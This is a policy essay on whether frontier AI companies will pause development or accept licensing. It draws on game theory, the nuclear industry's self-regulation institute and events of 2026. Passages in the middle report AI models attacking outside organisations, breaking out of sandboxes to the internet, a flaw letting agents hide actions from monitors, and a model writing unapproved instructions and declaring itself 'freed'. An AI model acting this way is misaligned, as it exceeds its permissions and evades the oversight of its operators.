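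Withholding a finished model costs more, because the company has already paid for the training. Withdrawing a released model is harder still, because it cuts off revenue and breaks products that customers have built on it. Merck withdrew Vioxx, but AI companies have done little comparable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively, but the company simply restored the previous version. The government, not Anthropic, took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

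A developer could also stop building frontier AI altogether, but none of the leading companies has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

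### Why a company that wants to pause may continue

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, must each choose whether to pause or continue. The invented scores below combine each company's profit with the value it puts on avoiding a disaster.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

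A and B face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets nothing by pausing and 1 by continuing. Continuing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had paused.

If the government fines any company that continues, and the fine is worth 2 points, continuing alone brings 2 instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 from both pausing. If both companies continue, each gets −1, which is worse than the 0 from pausing alone. Pausing is then the better choice whatever the other company does. The fine also has to be likely. If the regulator catches only half the companies that continue, the average fine is 1 point, which just cancels the advantage of continuing.

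Companies might keep pausing without the threat of a fine if they face the same choice many times. Suppose A and B decide every three months, and each will pause only as long as the other does. A company that stops pausing gains 1 extra point immediately but loses 2 points in every later period, because both companies then get 1 point instead of 3. On these figures, a company should keep pausing if it values each period more than a third as much as the one before.

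That works only if each company can see what the other is doing and expects the contest to continue. A company has little reason to fear retaliation if it thinks a few months of progress could put it permanently ahead. This is a realistic worry, since Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its successors had been speeding up progress since about the summer. Competitors also risk breaking antitrust law if they agree to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

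The example assumes that both companies would like a joint pause. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and partly because he expects great benefits from AI. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. If he would not, Anthropic might accept a limit on the pace of AI development but would still oppose a law that stopped it.

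### The nuclear industry's institute

The best-known precedent for self-regulation of a dangerous technology is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. American nuclear plant owners founded it in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and still fund it. Teams that include experts from other plants inspect each site. The institute scores the plant from 1 (best) to 4 and does not publish the result.

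Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes the institute's success to this harsh but private review and to the involvement of chief executives, who must attend a meeting about the evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

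In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees calls the institute a surprising success. As his title suggests, each owner's future depended on how the others behaved, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. The owners also had a financial reason to cooperate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the institute's inspections affect the premiums the industry's mutual insurer charges. Jack Devanney, a blogger who considers the institute far more effective than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes that a plant outside it would find insurance almost impossible to get.

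Peer pressure was not always enough. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant for years, but the owner made major changes only after the NRC closed the reactors in 1987. The NRC may now be weaker. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) reported after a roundtable in February that a series of developments had challenged the NRC's independence, and suggested that the institute could publicly support a strong regulator.

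David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on the institute's advisory board, recommended it as a model for AI in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He argued that companies regulate themselves mainly because they fear a disaster, or fear that the government will otherwise impose something worse. AI companies share only some of the conditions that made the institute work.

| Feature | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI companies in December 2026 |
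|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | An accident at one plant threatens them all | Partly, though a company may also win customers from a disgraced rival |
| Peer review | Experts from other plants take part in inspections | No, but outside evaluators examine some companies by agreement |
| Insurance tied to inspections | Yes, through a mutual insurer | No |
| A regulator in the background | The NRC can close a plant | Partly, since the government has blocked models without publishing a standard |

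The differences in the middle two rows come largely from competition. Most electricity companies served their own regions with similar equipment, so they lost little by showing a visitor how their plant worked. AI companies compete for the same customers, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Victor expects few of them to lend key employees to a joint inspection team or risk losing their intellectual property, but he thinks enough other engineers care about safety to staff the team.

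The restrictions of June 2026 are evidence against Victor's view that the American government has lost its ability to intervene credibly in AI, but they were a poor incentive for self-regulation. A nuclear plant that does well in inspections can expect less trouble from the NRC, whereas AI companies had no published standard to meet.

The institute also asked much less of its members than a pause would require of AI developers. It asked them to run their reactors more carefully, which often made the plants more productive. It did not ask them to stop building better reactors while competitors continued.

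### The pauses of 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its safety policy to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It removed the promise in February 2026 and, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, replaced it with safety goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the others continued, which is the reasoning in the two-company example.

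Both companies nevertheless paused work that summer, after their models attacked outside organisations during tests. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported two weeks later that Anthropic had done something similar.

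Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, as part of its pause, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Axios also observed that neither company was stopping, and that both now preferred the milder word "pacing".

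The table lists the main decisions to pause training or withhold a model.

| Dates in 2026 | What the company stopped | Trigger | Length | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | METR and Redwood Research reported on the attack |
| Summer | Anthropic: some training of unreleased models | Attacks during tests | Several weeks | None announced |
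| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A model reached the internet | 11 days | None announced before the restart |
| From late September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own tests | No end date | None announced |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks | METR evaluates the company, but Anthropic decides when to resume |

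Before ending its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their isolated environments. The agents broke out through previously unknown software flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this wording does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

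OpenAI announced the restart three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published the results of an earlier pilot review, which had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches.

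OpenAI gave up more by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which was close to release. During training, the model had sometimes inserted unapproved instructions into notes about its work. Entrepreneur reports that in one case it wrote that it was "freed" and answered to no one, though OpenAI called this behaviour extremely rare. Businesses do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had both a commercial and a safety reason to withhold the model. A model that obeyed its customers perfectly but could help some of them make a weapon would be a harder test of the company's restraint.

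Other developers have said less. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Google disclosed that month that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies in May. It did so only after The Wall Street Journal inquired, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If companies can keep incidents like this quiet for months, their competitors can't be sure that a company that promises to pause has done so.

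### Anthropic's delay in November

The pause that began in November is the best evidence so far that a developer will slow down without an accident forcing it to. Anthropic decided that its next model needed better security and alignment, so it postponed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

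The real loss is probably smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, more than 100 others will follow, and the company has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic has promised to extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

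Anthropic also announced that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A company that believed the longer wait was necessary for safety would be taking a serious risk by waiting only two weeks. It would also be doing less alone than it would accept if its rivals had to do the same, as the two-company example predicts.

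Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore drop them without breaking a promise, whereas it had to rewrite its policy before it could drop its old pledge that way.

### The White House accord and outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. An opinion article in Common Dreams called it potentially disastrous to rely on such a promise for a technology whose makers warn of catastrophe.

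Since the accord carries no legal penalty, it does not change the scores in the example. It could still help companies cooperate if auditors showed each one that the others were keeping their word. Amodei makes a similar argument for "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as an employee. He took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

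Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Both companies have since acted on their pledges. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. But Mowshowitz says neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, because the companies have secrets to protect. Victor thinks the arrangement lacks the nuclear institute's independence. An evaluator who finds a problem can report it but cannot stop a training run from restarting.

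### Investors and computing contracts

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in the largest offering on record. Before the sale, Common Dreams argued that Congress should postpone it until a licensing system was in place, because the sale would give millions of shareholders a reason to oppose any slowdown. Amodei himself has said that trillions of dollars of capital are lined up against even a slight restraint.

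The same article cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over about ten years, about 80 per cent of which it cannot cancel. (The $1 trillion reported earlier for its infrastructure may include other commitments.) Spread evenly, $518 billion is about $1 billion a week, so a six-week delay covers about $6 billion of computing. Anthropic could still use most of that computing to serve customers and run smaller experiments. A pause of several years would be much harder, because new models are supposed to bring in the revenue that pays for the contracts.

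Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after the share offering, so investors did not prevent a short delay. The offering may even have made the delay easier to afford. But the share price had fallen below the offering price the week before the announcement, and if it stays there, managers will be under more pressure to release something new. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but the law does not require them to slow down.

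In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman also acknowledged that the September pause had hurt the company competitively, and wrote that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply.

### What developers have said about licensing

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke licences. When a senator suggested the NRC as a model, he called it "a great analogy", according to Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. He also said regulation would be easier because few companies could afford to build such systems. Gary Marcus, who testified beside him and also wanted licensing, warned that large companies might use the rules to keep smaller ones out.

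Two months later, a group that included staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). It listed licences among the options and concluded that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough.

OpenAI was less enthusiastic once legislators proposed rules. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down, but not to obtain a licence. The governor vetoed it. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, and that May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

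By 2026 the company had changed its position again. In June it said that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 9 September, after the attack on Hugging Face, it called for mandatory national safety regulation. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed capability levels. Their proposal would put the burden of proof on developers, but they did not say who would enforce it.

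Anthropic has moved more steadily towards supporting strict regulation. During the debate over SB 1047, it asked California to remove most of the bill's powers to act before a harm occurred and to rely on penalties afterwards. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, the California disclosure law. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a frontier model that poses an unacceptable risk. He compares such mandatory rules to those for aircraft and drugs.

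Amodei's proposal is a form of approval regulation, but not clearly a licence. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile summary of the plan, says the government could block a model through "a defined administrative process". That phrase leaves open whether the company or the government would have the burden of proof. Because the present evidence is so inconclusive, who has that burden matters more than most of the rest of the plan.

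Meta and Nvidia have been more consistently opposed. Meta fought SB 1047, and in 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. Meta released its main models at the time for anyone to download, and licensing would have been especially hard on such models. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and accused him of thinking that only Anthropic should build it. Huang also warned that separate state laws would halt the industry. Both companies signed the White House accord, which burdened them much less than a licence would.

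### Sincere concern or protection from rivals

Critics have long suspected that the leading developers want regulation to hold back their competitors. Hot Air makes this charge against Amodei, arguing that his rules would rely on evaluators and safety groups with close ties to Anthropic. It also notes that he wants regulation but does not want AI development to stop.

The charge is easier to test against what the companies asked for than against their stated motives. A company seeking protection would want rules that burden small competitors, a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits for anyone who complies. Amodei asks for none of these. His proposed rules would cover only frontier developers, states could go further in most areas, and companies that complied could still be sued. Anthropic also opposed the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating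 AI, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

Other parts of his plan would help Anthropic. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hinder its Chinese competitors. A speed limit on the whole industry could also preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead. But the leader would also lose the most from waiting to use its models, because they would be the most capable. Companies that employ or pay the evaluators should not choose them, whatever the companies' motives. Bank supervisors avoid this problem because they work for the government.

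OpenAI's record fits the suspicion better. It asked for licences when there was no bill to pass, then opposed a weaker law when California was about to adopt one. Brockman also helped fund a political group, founded in 2025, that campaigns against strict state rules. OpenAI renewed its support for mandatory regulation after an embarrassing accident, when several states had already passed laws. This doesn't prove that Altman was insincere in 2023. The political climate had changed, Chinese competitors had caught up quickly, and somebody can honestly want one national licence while opposing a state law. But OpenAI has changed its position so often that legislators have little reason to rely on its promises.

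The physicist Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for a pause, blames the whole industry. He argues in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* that companies stalled regulation for years and so created the race that they now say forces them to continue. He is partly right. If Congress had passed a law in 2023, it could have applied the same penalty to every American developer before they had made such large commitments. But Anthropic lobbied differently from Meta, and even a united industry could not have guaranteed that Congress would act.

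The same person can also fear both the technology and competitors. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus. A company has to disclose risks in a prospectus, partly to protect itself from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of sincerity. Delaying a model by six weeks is stronger evidence because the company gives something up by waiting.

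### What to expect

Developers will probably keep pausing training for a few weeks after serious incidents, and sometimes before them. They have done so several times, and the expense did not ruin them. They will probably also withhold models that customers could not trust. They are much less likely to pause voluntarily for a year or more, because a competitor could overtake them in that time, and no developer has yet taken that risk. They are also much less likely to withdraw a profitable model over a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

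Developers seem more likely to accept a licence voluntarily than to pause voluntarily for long, as long as the licence also binds their competitors. Both leading companies now say they want mandatory rules, and Amodei concedes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But their support may weaken when a bill sets a deadline, a standard of proof or a power to stop training. OpenAI's support weakened in 2024, when the requirements were much milder.

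Developers' responses to the bills before Congress should be a better indication of whether they will accept a licence than the essays of 2026. A developer that means what it says about mandatory rules could endorse a licensing bill like the MONITOR Act. It could also sign a contract that lets an outside evaluator keep a training run stopped until the evaluator is satisfied. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced such a contract, although either could sign one without waiting for Congress.
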